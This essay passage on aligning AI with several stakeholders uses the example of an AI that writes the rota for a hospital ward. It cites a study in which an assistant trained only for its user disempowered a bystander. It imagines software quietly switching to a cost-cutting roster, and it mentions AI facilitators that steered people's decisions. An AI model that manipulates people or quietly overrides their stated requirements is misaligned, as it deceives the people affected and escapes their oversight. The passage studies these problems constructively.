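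Someone therefore has to choose which agents count and how much. The four tests can help establish that a hospital ward is an agent and a crowd in a shopping mall is not, but they don't show how to weigh the ward's goals against a nurse's. Yang and colleagues faced a small version of this choice when they trained an assistant to help the user and the bystander equally. In 106 layouts where an assistant trained only for the user had disempowered the bystander, the new training increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals, and Yang and colleagues note that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise.

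No formula will remove the need to make this choice. But designers of ordinary assistants also make it, usually in favour of whoever pays for the system. They could make it openly and let the people affected revise it.

### A hospital roster

Suppose that a hospital buys an AI system to write the shifts for a ward of thirty nurses. One of them, Ana, has a class on Tuesday evenings. The ward wants an experienced nurse on every shift, and management wants to spend less on overtime. They consider four ways to write the roster:

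| Method | Ana | Ward | Management |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software fills each shift at the lowest cost | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| Every nurse has fixed days off | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Nurses swap shifts freely | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| Nurses swap shifts, and the software blocks unsafe swaps | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

Under the proposal, the system should choose the fourth method, which leaves nurses free to arrange their own lives, lets the ward protect its patients and keeps costs within limits management can accept. A system that simply obeyed management might choose the first.

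Now suppose management cuts the overtime budget and can no longer accept the fourth method. No method is then acceptable to everyone, and Bennett expects a group in that situation to splinter. If the software quietly switched to the first method, costs would fall for a while, but then some nurses might call in sick on days they had asked to have off, and the ward might start keeping an unofficial roster. A better system would tell everyone that their requirements conflict, suggest small changes that would resolve the conflict, such as twelve hours of overtime a week or one missed class a month, and leave the choice to the people responsible.

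During a flu outbreak, even that might not be enough, and the ward might need Ana every Tuesday. Most people would put the patients first, because they could die and she would only miss a class. This judgment comes from comparing the harms, not from the proposal. But the proposal does give the hospital a reason to set an end date for the emergency rules and to let Ana appeal to a person.

Boer and Sileno, in *Anchoring Distributed Agency*, point out that the design of such a system also distributes powers, duties, access to information and opportunities to contest decisions. For the ward, it matters whether Ana can find out why she got a shift, whether the nurses can change the system's priorities without asking the company that sold it, and who has to prove that a shift is unsafe.

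Heitzig and Potham's objective would handle much of this without counting the ward as an agent, because patients and nurses are all individuals who lose power when staffing is unsafe. It might still let the ward lose the ability to write a roster, since the software does it so well. To prevent this, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI system plan as if there were a small chance that it would start acting at random. It would then have a reason to keep people able to manage without it.

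A hospital could test the two approaches by randomly assigning some wards to the lowest-cost method and others to the one with safe swaps. After a year, researchers could compare costs, patient safety and how often nurses got the days they asked for. They could also turn the software off for a week, with a backup ready, and see which wards could still produce a safe roster. Asking the nurses whether they liked the system would not be enough, because people have approved of AI facilitators that steered their decisions.

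Letting an AI system draw up the staff roster for one ward is a small step. But if the same system came to staff every hospital in a country, and nobody remembered how to do it, managers would have gradually handed over a large part of health policy.
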